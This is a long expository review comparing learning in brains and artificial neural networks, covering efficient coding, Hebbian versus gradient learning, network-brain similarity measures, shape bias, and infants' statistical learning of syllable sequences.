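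Passi and colleagues ran this procedure on 10,000 photographs. Early layers came to respond to edges and colours, and later layers to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise the later features, the researchers selected images that strongly activated a unit in the last layer in one direction or the other. Participants saw a group of 24 such images and chose which of two further groups matched it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 87% for the network trained with this procedure, 68% for an untrained network of the same design, and 96% for one trained on about a million labelled images. When the researchers applied the procedure only to the last layer and left the others random, accuracy was 60%, so the useful features must have been built up over several layers. People also responded faster to features with higher variance, although the correlation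 was modest, at 0.37.

The researchers then compared the network with the human brain, using recordings from eight people who each viewed roughly 10,000 photographs in an MRI scanner. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the network's activity to the brain's responses and tested it on about 1,000 other photographs. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. After learning from only 1,000 photographs, the network predicted activity in the higher areas of the ventral visual cortex, which supports object recognition, much better than an untrained network did.

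A hybrid network, which began with this procedure and then learned to classify objects by backpropagation, did better still in the later layers. With 1,000 photographs, it also clearly outperformed a network trained only by backpropagation. With 10,000, the two scored similarly, so starting with local statistics helped most when data were scarce.

Classification showed the same dependence on data. Passi and colleagues trained networks on 10 to 100 categories, with 10 to 100 images in each. The hybrid networks were more accurate in every combination, but their advantage shrank as the number of categories grew. In another test, they froze the first five layers after the unsupervised stage and trained only the rest. Accuracy fell only a little, whereas it fell a great deal when the five frozen layers had random weights. Scrambling the elements of the learned weights removed the benefit, so the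 benefit depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their sizes.

These results make it hard to argue that complex, brain-like features require an error signal that passes through every layer. They are weaker evidence about how synapses learn. Passi and colleagues computed the principal components directly from the covariance matrix and did not simulate neurons finding them by Oja's rule or a similar one. They also supplied the oriented filters in advance, so the network could not show how sensitivity to orientation develops. They tested how recognisable the features were and how well they predicted brain activity, but not how finely the network registered changes in common and rare features. They also conclude that strong performance still needs supervision. A brain could use local statistics to build its early representations and some form of error-driven learning to refine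 them.

### Where the explanations overlap

A learning system has a goal, limits on how well it can achieve that goal, and a procedure for changing its connections. An explanation of one may be compatible with several explanations of the others, so it is slightly misleading to treat gradient descent, scarce resources and local rules as rival explanations.

Hebb's rule is itself a gradient rule for a suitable goal. If a neuron's output is y = Σᵢwᵢxᵢ, the slope of ½y² with respect to wᵢ is yxᵢ, which is the Hebbian change. So a neuron that follows Hebb's rule climbs the gradient of its own output variance, provided its inputs average zero. The conclusion that the brain uses "something like gradient descent" is therefore too loose unless it specifies whose error or performance the gradient concerns. Koplow and colleagues also found that gradient descent with weight decay can look Hebbian, which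 is another reason not to treat the two as opposites.

*Efficient coding under constraint drives neural systems towards criticality and sloppiness* (2026) combines all three explanations in one derivation. It writes Fisher information as J = gᵀAg, where g lists how steeply each neuron's response changes with the stimulus and A is the precision matrix, the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. It then sets A = WWᵀ and performs gradient ascent on J under a limit on total precision. One term of the resulting update is proportional to ggᵀW, which the paper calls Hebb-like because it combines the neurons' sensitivity with the existing weights. The update reduces to this term only when the terms that enforce the limit are dropped. W also describes the precision of the whole population, so its entries need not correspond to individual synapses, and the derivation is therefore more useful for showing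 that the explanations can fit together than as a proposal for what a synapse does.

Learning without labels or rewards is also compatible with gradient descent. In *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks*, Urbach and Schneidman (2025) trained groups of networks without labels or shared weights. Each network saw a fixed part of every image, about a tenth in the main experiments, and used gradient descent to make its code agree with the other networks' codes for the same image and differ from their codes for other images. The trained codes revealed an image's category more reliably than those of untrained networks. If brains turn out to learn the match from passive exposure, that will show that they need no labels or rewards, but they might still be following the gradient of an unsupervised objective.

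The match counts against some ways the brain might learn. If a learner improved its sensitivity to every feature at the same speed and had no lasting limit, no match would develop, so brains probably don't learn that way. A match also wouldn't develop in a system whose representations ignored the statistics of its inputs, unless evolution had built it in. Many combinations of learning rules and limits remain possible, including unfinished gradient descent, gradient descent under a resource limit, and local rules with too few neurons to cover every feature.

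### An experiment to separate them

Two proposals from this literature could lead to a better test. Passi and colleagues predict that people who look at images with new statistics, without doing any task, will become sensitive to the features that vary most, perhaps within minutes or hours. Benjamin and colleagues propose training people on a task while independently varying how common a feature is and how reliable the feedback is.

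A combined experiment would use unfamiliar shapes that vary continuously, because people already have a lifetime of experience with orientation and perhaps some inherited bias. The experimenter would first adjust the shapes until people could discriminate them equally well across the whole range. One group would then learn to make fine judgements about the shapes with feedback, while another group would see the same shapes during an unrelated task. Some shapes would appear three times as often as others, and the common shapes would differ between participants. After many sessions, all shapes would appear equally often. The experimenter would track discrimination thresholds across the whole range, testing without feedback and on separate days so that short-term adaptation could wear off.

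The table gives the predictions of a simple version of each explanation. The local rule is Oja's, with fewer neurons than features.

| Stage | Gradient descent on task errors | Efficient code with a fixed budget | Local rule driven by inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training with unequal frequencies | Common values lead at first, then rare ones catch up | Common values keep a steady lead | The lead grows until neurons ignore rare values |
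| Frequencies become equal | Rare values improve at no cost to common ones | Rare values improve and common ones get worse | Little changes |
| Exposure without a task | No lead for common values | Common values lead if the code adapts to everything seen | Common values lead |

The equations for Oja's rule imply that once a neuron has settled on one feature, making another equally frequent, so that both have the same variance, does not, on average, push the neuron towards it. In practice, chance differences between samples would cause some drift, so the experimenter might also reverse the frequencies and see whether people's preferences changed to match.

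The training task would have to get harder as people improved. Otherwise, learning about rare values could stall because people were already doing well enough, and the steady lead for common values would look like the effect of a fixed budget. Calculating the total number of just-noticeable steps across the range at each stage would also help, because this number stays constant under a fixed budget but can rise if learning is unfinished.

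Even a clear result would not fully identify the learning rule. If only the group with feedback developed a lead for common values, that would be evidence against local rules driven only by inputs. But a local rule combined with a broadcast reward signal might give the same result as gradient descent, since both respond to success and failure. If the passive group also developed the lead, and rare values later caught up without losses elsewhere, gradient descent on an unsupervised goal such as reconstruction would remain a good candidate. Thresholds could then narrow down the goal and the limits of learning, but only measurements of the signals that reach individual synapses could show how the brain changes its connections.

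## Agreement and disagreement in how objects are represented

Researchers can change an orientation or a hue one degree at a time and compare a network's sensitivity with how common each value is. They cannot do this with objects, because nobody can list all the features that distinguish a dog from a chair, let alone count how often each occurs. Instead, they show a network and a brain the same photographs and compare the whole patterns of activity. By some measures the two are very similar, but these measures are more sensitive to some features than others, and they provide little evidence about how either system learned.

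### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

An encoding score measures how well a linear map from a network's activity predicts the brain's responses. Suppose a unit's activity is 1, 2 and 3 for three photographs, and a spot in the visual cortex responds to them with 5, 7 and 9. Doubling the unit's activity and adding 3 predicts the responses exactly. With thousands of units, a map has enough adjustable weights to fit almost any set of responses, so researchers fit it on some photographs and test it on others.

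Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a network with the brain without needing a map between them. It measures the distance between the activity for each pair of photographs, separately in the network and the brain, and then correlates the two lists of distances. In a network, the distances might be 1 between a dog and a wolf, 4 between the dog and a car, and 5 between the wolf and the car. If the corresponding distances in the brain are 2, 3 and 4, the order is the same and the rank correlation is 1, although the spacing differs.

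A linear map can amplify a feature that barely affects the network's activity, whereas representational similarity analysis (RSA) weights each feature roughly in proportion to the variance it causes in that activity.

Neither score shows whether two systems perform the same computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A program using this technique can perform the same calculation as an ordinary program, step by step, while its internal states look unrelated to the ordinary program's. Two networks that compute different things can also have very similar activity.

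### Dimensions that many networks share

Networks might resemble the brain because engineers gave them a suitable architecture and task, or because almost any system that learns from natural images develops certain features. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) tested these possibilities by measuring which parts of a network's representation also appear in other networks and which also appear in the brain.

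They used about 72,000 photographs to split the activity of each layer into its principal components. They then tried to predict each component's values for 872 other photographs from the activity of every other network in the same set, one network at a time, and called the median correlation the component's universality. Its brain similarity is the corresponding score for predictions from brain activity, averaged over eight people who had viewed the 872 photographs in an MRI scanner.

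Chen and Bonner analysed three sets of trained networks and one untrained set. Each set varied something different.

| What varied | Networks | Components | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | The same, allowing for variance rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
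| Random weights, no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components were found in only one network, and brain activity did not predict them. A small group was strongly shared with both other networks and the brain. Very few were shared with the brain but not with other networks, so a network's particular architecture or task contributed little to its resemblance to the brain.

Components with high variance are easier to predict from anything, which could by itself make universality and brain similarity rise together. The last column of the table shows the correlations after controlling for each component's variance rank. In the trained networks, they fell by roughly half but did not disappear.

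Untrained networks also share components, because photographs have regularities that remain even after random filtering. The correlation between universality and brain similarity is the highest in the table for these networks, but it measures only how consistently the two rise together. The rise was shallow, and even the most widely shared components of untrained networks were much less brain-like than those of trained networks, so training must have added most of the resemblance.

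Some of the shared components are complex. Chen and Bonner examined the 100 most universal components from the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks. These components grouped photographs by content, such as people, sports, animals and food. The distances between photographs correlated at 0.37 with distances between the meanings of their captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal components.

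Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its ten or five most universal components and compared it with the brain by RSA. The trained networks' scores did not fall, and on average they rose slightly. This supports the conclusion that a small shared core accounts for the usual similarity scores. It also shows that those scores are an undemanding test, because a network can lose nearly all of its components without scoring lower.

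Chen and Bonner predicted network activity from brain activity, so their method can identify what a network shares with the brain but cannot detect anything the brain represents that the networks lack. They also kept only each unit's strongest response anywhere in the image, which discards most of the information about where things are.

Two explanations remain possible for the dimensions that networks and brains share. One extends efficient coding from edges to objects, and holds that the shared dimensions would be the best way to encode natural images at every stage of processing. The other is that networks and brains both recover the real causes of an image, such as objects, materials and lighting, because difficult visual tasks require it. These explanations could be hard to tell apart, since the objects in a scene are also much of what makes its pixels predictable.

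### Do models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If that were true, the networks' resemblance to the brain might be another case of the same convergence.

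The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' capability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of larger models raise some of these scores even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models have more units per layer, and with only about a thousand test items, chance correlations between thousands of units add up. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs to choose from.

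To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly mismatched the images and captions, recalculated the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. They repeated this many times to find the range of scores that chance alone produces. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), counting anything below the threshold as zero. With a threshold of 0.3, a raw score of 0.4 becomes about 0.14.

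Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once. The correction reduced the correlation between its scores and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart the neighbours are. The researchers therefore propose that networks converge on local neighbourhoods only.

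That conclusion may be too narrow, because the two measures differ in two ways. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, while the neighbour count is local and does not depend on them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these differences with a measure that is global but does not depend on numerical distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counted the links that two models share. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also rose with capability, and it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the neighbour count across the 204 pairs.

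You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its length differed between the two models. The weight is exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the two lengths after rescaling and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.01. At these tolerances, the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value. A stricter test inevitably lowers the score somewhat. The more telling result is that the increase with capability also flattened, so agreement on exact distances was not much better among more capable models.

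The shared bias towards common features concerns sensitivity, which depends on distances between representations. Two models could agree about every item's nearest neighbours while one spread common items widely and the other squeezed them together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis, in its idealised form, implies that pairwise distances should agree, which counting shared neighbours does not test. Agreement about neighbours is therefore compatible with the shared bias but is not evidence for it.

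Most of Chen and Bonner's results avoid the problem of inflated scores. They tested their predictions on photographs not used for fitting, so an unrelated representation should score about zero however many units it has. For RSA, they chose the best layer using one half of the photographs and reported its score on the other half.

### Simple features take up more of the variance

A score that isn't inflated by chance can still mislead if a few features dominate the activity it compares. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, demonstrated this with networks whose correct computation they knew exactly. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four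 other inputs was odd or even, which can only be determined from all four together.

The network learned both features perfectly and used each for one output. Yet in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained more than half of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Part of this gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the gap narrowed when the researchers trained it on the hard feature first. But the gap did not close, partly because a network can build a hard feature in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

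A small calculation shows how this affects RSA. Suppose a network represents two independent yes-or-no features along separate directions, with values of ±3 for the easy one and ±1 for the hard one. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance. The squared distance between two images is 36 if they differ only in the easy feature and 4 if they differ only in the hard one. Over many images with evenly balanced features, these distances correlate at 0.99 with those of a network that represents only the easy feature and at 0.11 with those of a network that represents only the hard one, even though the original network computes both.

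Lampinen and colleagues found such distortions in trained networks. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features.

Encoding scores have a related weakness. If an easy feature causes 90% of the variance in a brain area's responses, a model that contains only that feature can reach a correlation of about 0.95, the square root of 0.9. It is unknown whether brains have a bias toward easy features. Lampinen and colleagues raise the possibility, and note that the brain may use learning rules other than gradient descent and has to save energy. Either could shift the bias.

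A feature's frequency also affected its share of the variance. In another experiment, some features appeared in half of the examples and others in a tenth. The rarer features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, even though the network again computed all of them perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more gradient updates and are therefore learned earlier, much as in the reconstruction networks.

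Part of this effect comes from how variance is calculated, however. A yes-or-no feature varies most when it is present half the time, so the common features would cause about 2.8 times as much variance as the rare ones even if all of them shifted the activity by the same amount. Comparing the sizes of the shifts would show how much learning adds.

Networks do not always represent easy features most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, because they could read it from a single pixel. Residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, represented shape most strongly, although they too learned colour first and shape last. When each image contained three objects and the networks had to answer different questions about them, residual networks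 no longer represented shape most strongly.

These results suggest two explanations for why networks and brains converge. In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues say that the systems may agree mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every representation whether or not they matter most. More optimistically, all learning systems may face the same constraints on what they can compute or learn efficiently. Chen and Bonner's shared components fit either explanation. Their correction for variance rank shows that high variance alone doesn't explain universality, but a component with low variance can still be simple. Deciding between the explanations would require measuring how hard each shared component is to compute from the pixels.

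### Texture and shape

A network can represent a feature without relying on it to make decisions, so some researchers test decisions directly. In the best-known test, published in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and recorded which category a network or a person chose. The shape bias is the number of choices that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

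People nearly always choose the shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70–80% of trials. Both people and networks can label ordinary photographs of cats correctly, which had concealed a large difference in the evidence they rely on.

This difference varies among networks that learn by gradient descent. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, compared with 96% for people. The training images also matter. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks learn to rely on shape when their training imitates how human vision develops.

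A high shape bias is weaker evidence of human-like vision than it appears, because the formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that picks the shape 20 times in 100, the texture 60 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 25%, and so does one that picks the shape twice, the texture six times and something else 92 times.

The images also have flaws. In the standard set, the conflicting texture fills the background as well as the object. When *Visual Anagrams* removed it from the background, the scores of ordinary networks rose about as much as they do after training on images with altered textures. Some of the apparent gain from that training may therefore come from ignoring backgrounds. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes images in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the object it came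 from. A network that picks the "texture" category for such an image might be responding to shape.

### When better classifiers are worse models of vision

For several years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted activity in the visual cortex better. Neuroscientists therefore had reason to expect that advances in engineering would also produce better models of the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the relationship has reversed.

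Their first evidence comes from Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. It includes recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. The best predictions of these recordings improved as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses. The best predictions got worse as accuracy rose further.

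Linsley and colleagues then tested hundreds of publicly available networks on other recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural images. Of these, 111 classified images about as accurately as people and four did better. Again, the relationship between a network's accuracy and how well it predicted the neurons' responses was positive among less accurate networks and negative among the rest. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, predicted the responses no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. No design choice that the researchers examined, including size, architecture and amount of training data, explained which of the more accurate networks matched the neurons better.

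A network's prediction score can fall even if the network keeps its brain-like features. The Brain-Score procedure reduces the network's activity to fewer dimensions, then fits a linear map to predict brain activity. If a more capable network keeps the old features but adds many strong new ones, the reduction could discard some of the features the network shares with the brain. Refitting the maps with more dimensions would test this.

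The third comparison avoids this weakness because it concerns decisions. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of an image they considered most useful for recognising the object. The researchers calculated how strongly each pixel affected the networks' decisions. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images matched people best, capturing about half of the variance in the maps of people's marks. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

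All three comparisons are correlations across networks that differ in many ways, so they don't show that accuracy itself causes the divergence. An intervention by the same group suggests that greater accuracy need not lead to divergence. Their method, harmonisation, adds a term to the loss that penalises a network for relying on different parts of an image from those people rely on. Harmonised networks relied on more human-like features and also predicted inferotemporal activity better. They still learned by gradient descent, but with a different goal.

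Linsley and colleagues' findings are compatible with Chen and Bonner's, because networks can share a core of representations with each other and the brain while differing in everything else. Chen and Bonner also found that similarity to the brain varied considerably between networks. The more accurate networks may have learned extra regularities of internet photographs that help classification but play no part in a monkey's vision.

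### The objection from psychology

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a more fundamental criticism. They argue that benchmarks score models on how well they predict responses to collections of photographs, without testing which features produce the predictions. Many features are correlated in such collections, so a model can score well by using a feature that the brain does not use.

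Suppose a brain area distinguishes animals from tools, and 90% of the animals in a set of photographs stand on grass, compared with 10% of the tools. A model that detects only grass will correlate at 0.8 with the brain area. If the experimenter photographs half the animals and half the tools on grass, the correlation falls to zero. Bowers and colleagues want more experiments of the second kind, which change one factor at a time to test a hypothesis. They also argue that networks explain almost none of psychologists' findings from such experiments.

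The journal published many replies. Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so when one network fails, researchers can reject it and use what they learned to build the next. They also pointed out that networks, unlike most psychological theories, make predictions for any image, so researchers can test them on both photographs and laboratory stimuli. DiCarlo and colleagues defended shared benchmarks and proposed adding more experiments to them instead of building a separate model for each phenomenon.

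The replies are a good defence of networks as a research tool, but a weaker defence of the claim that existing high scores show human-like vision, which is the claim that matters for comparing two kinds of learning. The studies of orientation and hue largely avoid the objection, because the researchers varied a single feature and altered the training images to see whether sensitivity changed accordingly. The evidence about objects relies much more on photographs whose features nobody controlled.

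### Shared images or shared learning

When networks and brains represent objects similarly, the cause could be the images they learn from, the way they learn, or both. Chen and Bonner's main comparisons cannot separate these causes. Their trained networks differed in starting weights, architecture and task, but all of them learned by gradient descent, and those within each set learned from the same collection of photographs.

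In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared four networks that had the same architecture and task but had learned from different collections of photographs, such as single objects, complex scenes, faces and places. The networks still shared some components, and these were again the most brain-like. So the agreement does not depend on a particular set of images, although the analysis included only four networks and all the photographs showed the same visual world.

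Passi and colleagues built a network layer by layer without backpropagation, keeping the strongest principal components at each layer. Its learning procedure therefore differs from that of gradient-trained networks, and it also bears on whether efficient coding can extend to objects. They draw on a theory that the main difficulty in later stages of vision is estimating complex features from limited experience, so the brain should give most resources to the features that vary most. Keeping the strongest components follows that principle. Nobody has yet reported whether this network learns the components that gradient-trained networks share.

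Similarity to the brain is a poor guide to the learning rule. Harmonisation changed a network's similarity to the brain without changing its learning rule, and Passi and colleagues obtained a good deal of similarity with a different rule. Common images and gradient descent are also not enough to produce a close match, since the more accurate networks in Linsley and colleagues' comparison had both and still did not match the brain closely.

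An experiment could separate the causes by training networks of one architecture under every combination of two learning procedures and two sets of images. The procedures would be gradient descent on a task and Passi and colleagues' layer-by-layer method. The image sets would have to differ in more than subject matter, for example in which features of objects occur together. If networks trained on the same images shared components whatever the procedure, and those components changed with the images, the agreement would come mainly from the data. If networks trained with the same procedure resembled each other across both image sets, the procedure would explain more of the agreement. Brain recordings could then show which of the shared components people also have, but they could not test how different training images affect those components in people, because everyone available for scanning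 has learned from the ordinary world.

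## How infants and networks learn which events follow which

The shared bias concerns how often features occur, but learners also pick up which events tend to follow which. Infants do this within minutes, and networks trained by gradient descent can do it too. The comparison is more direct than in vision, because both can learn from the same stream of sounds.

### Two minutes of nonsense syllables

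In 1996, the psychologists Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old infants two minutes of synthesised speech. It consisted of four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", each occurring 45 times in random order but never twice in a row. The voice was monotone, with no pauses or stresses to show where words began.

The only clue was the transitional probability between syllables. For two syllables X and Y, this is the share of X's occurrences that Y immediately follows:

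P(Y|X) = (number of times XY occurs)/(number of times X occurs)

Each syllable belonged to only one word, so "da" always followed "bi", a transitional probability of 1. Any of the three other words could follow "bidaku", so each transition across a word boundary had a probability of about 1/3.

After the stream, the infants heard one three-syllable string at a time, repeated for as long as they kept looking at a blinking light. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders that had never occurred in the stream. Another 24 listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. Infants often attend longer to what is unfamiliar, so the researchers concluded that the infants had learned the words. Strings that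 were words for half the infants were not words for the rest, which rules out a simple preference for certain sounds.

The differences are under a second, but Aslin (2017) reports in *Statistical learning* that dozens of studies have since confirmed this kind of learning in other senses and species. Even sleeping newborns' brains respond to the boundaries in such a stream, according to *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* (2009).

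In the second experiment, each part-word occurred only about 15 times in the stream, a third as often as a word, so the infants might have responded to how often they had heard each string. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, removed this difference in frequency, and infants still distinguished words from part-words.

In real speech, transitional probabilities are a weaker guide. *Beyond transitional probability computations* (Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat, 2012) cites an analysis of speech to children in which fewer than half of the units found this way were words, and more than three quarters of the words were missed. One-syllable words, for instance, contain no transitions between syllables. Infants also use other cues, such as stress, which eight-month-olds in one study relied on more than transitional probabilities.

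### Learning transitions by predicting the next syllable

A network can acquire transitional probabilities by trying to predict the next syllable. Suppose it has one input unit and one output unit for each of the 12 syllables. The current syllable switches on its input unit, whose weights give every candidate for the next syllable a score, zⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

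pⱼ = exp(zⱼ)/Σₖexp(zₖ)

The loss is −log p for the syllable that comes next. Its slope with respect to score j is pⱼ − yⱼ, where yⱼ is 1 for that syllable and 0 for the others. Averaged over all occurrences of the current syllable, yⱼ becomes the transitional probability qⱼ, and the average slope is pⱼ − qⱼ. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of any syllable that follows more often than the network predicts. It settles only when the predictions equal the transitional probabilities.

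If every score starts at 0, every syllable has a predicted probability of 1/12, or about 0.08. With a learning rate of 1, one averaged step within a word raises the correct syllable's score to 11/12 and lowers the other eleven to −1/12. The correct syllable's probability becomes e/(e + 11), or about 0.20. At a boundary, the scores of the three possible successors rise by 1/4 each, and each successor's probability reaches about 0.11. The calculation continues in the table.

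| Averaged steps | Correct syllable within a word | Each possible successor at a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.33 |

The infants heard each syllable 45 times in two minutes, which is enough for gradient descent, at least with steps this large. The network also needs no teacher, because the next syllable is the correct answer. Aslin and Saffran (2025) likewise describe what the infants did as unsupervised learning.

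This network receives only the current syllable as input. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, added a memory by feeding the hidden units' activity at each step back to them at the next. He trained such recurrent networks by backpropagation to predict the next item in a sequence. In one sequence, exactly three "u"s followed every "g". The current letter alone is not enough to predict when the run of "u"s will end, but the recurrent network learned to predict when the next consonant would come.

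Elman then joined 200 sentences from a 15-word vocabulary, without spaces, and trained a network on the resulting 4,963 letters. After ten passes, its prediction error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on. The boundaries were a matter of degree, so some letters, such as the "y" in "they", were hard to classify. Elman warned against treating this as a model of how children learn words, because prediction is not a language learner's main goal and words also have meanings and settings.

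A further simulation used whole words in short sentences. The network's outputs came close to the true probabilities of each possible next word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. Its internal activity also separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. However, Elman had averaged the activity for each word over all its contexts, and he acknowledged that this could produce such groups without any learning.

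Language models are much larger networks that also learn by predicting the next item. *BabyLM's First Words* (2025) applied Elman's idea to models that predict phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. It located word boundaries using changes in how predictable the next phoneme was. Its success suggests that the models had learned something about word-like units, but the paper does not claim that they simulate how children learn. *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures* (2026) extends the argument from sounds to dependency structures, the grammatical links between words. Even if a model and a child learn the same regularities, they may need very different amounts of language to do so.

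### Storing fragments and forgetting them

Perruchet and Vinter (1998) argued in *PARSER* that people can find the words without computing transitional probabilities or predicting anything. In their account, a listener takes in speech a few syllables at a time, remembers the fragments that recur and forgets the rest. Fragments within a word recur more often than those that cross a word boundary, so the listener ends up remembering the words.

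Their program, PARSER, starts by cutting the stream at random into fragments of one to three syllables. It stores each new fragment with a weight of 1 and adds 0.5 whenever that fragment recurs. Every stored fragment loses 0.05 each time the program takes in another one, and an extra 0.005 if the two share a syllable. A fragment that never recurs therefore disappears within 20 steps. A fragment that keeps a weight of at least 1 becomes a unit of perception, which lets the program build longer fragments. After the program recognises a whole word, its next fragment starts at the beginning of a word, which makes further errors less likely.

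When Perruchet and Vinter gave PARSER the same amount of speech as the infants, 93 of 100 runs had stored at least one of the two words used in the test, 52 had stored both, and none had stored either part-word. This is a good match, but the researchers had to raise the forgetting rate from 0.05 to 0.08 to get it, because pairs of the four words recurred so often that the program otherwise stored them as single units. They also suspected that the program would fail on real speech to infants, where many words would not recur before it had forgotten them.

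In a related experiment, adults learned words with high internal transitional probabilities better than words with lower ones, scoring 79% on the first and 72% on the second. PARSER did not reproduce this difference. Perruchet and Vinter suggested that one very frequent syllable might have helped people find the ends of some words. If people track transitional probabilities, the difference would need no such extra explanation.

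Chunking also seems to require attention, yet adults learned some words from a recording that played while they coloured pictures. They chose the correct word on 58.6% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. PARSER matched this score after processing only 3% of the recording, so occasional attention could have been enough. This explanation is harder to apply to the sleeping newborns.

Some chunking models have an explicit goal. MDLChunker, which Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat describe, stores a fragment only if doing so shortens the total description of its input. For example, replacing "ABC" with "X" cuts CABCRTPABCGAFABCLB from 18 letters to 12, which shortens the total if the definition of X takes less space than the six letters saved. As with efficient coding, the brain could reach this goal by many learning rules.

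### Words that nobody heard

If people store whole words, they should reject a word they have never heard, even if every transition in it is familiar. Ansgar Endress and Jacques Mehler tested this in 2009 with a stream that included "tazepi", "mizeru" and "tanoru", but never "tazeru", which they called a phantom-word. "Ta" led to "ze" half the time, and "ze" led to "ru" half the time, so "tazeru" had the same kind of transitions as the real words.

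Across several experiments, with up to 40 minutes of listening, 161 people chose the real words over phantom-words only 51.2% of the time, no better than guessing. When Endress and Mehler inserted 25-millisecond silences between words, people did choose the real ones. They concluded that people learn links between syllables from transitions alone, but not the words themselves.

Chunking models predict that people will prefer real words to phantom-words. In simulations by Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat, the chunking model PARSER favored the real words after only five exposures to each, whereas people in one of the original experiments still could not tell real words from phantom-words after 600 repetitions. They then repeated the experiment with five minutes of listening. Across three experiments with 108 people in total, participants chose real words over phantom-words about 60–63% of the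 time.

The reason for the disagreement is uncertain. Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat ruled out differences in the instructions and the mix of test items. Their own participants were French, and they suspect that the original Italian participants had trouble with a synthetic voice built from French sounds. They did not test Italian speakers.

Their third experiment also included part-words, which people had heard across word boundaries. Participants chose the real word over a part-word 72% of the time, but over a phantom-word only 60% of the time. Chunking models don't predict that phantom-words would be harder to reject than part-words, because these models can store a part-word but never a phantom-word. Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat reply that each phantom-word appeared three times as often as each part-word during the test, which could have made it seem familiar. Phantom-words could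 also be harder to reject because they resemble the real words, just as "potention" is harder to reject as an English word than "nalinten".

The phantom-word test shows how much context a learner uses, but little about how its connections change. A network that receives only the current syllable should accept "tazeru", because each of its transitions is familiar. Elman's kind of network also has access to earlier syllables, so with enough training it could learn that "taze" always leads to "pi", and should then reject "tazeru". Both networks learn by gradient descent, so the result is a poor test of whether a learner uses it.

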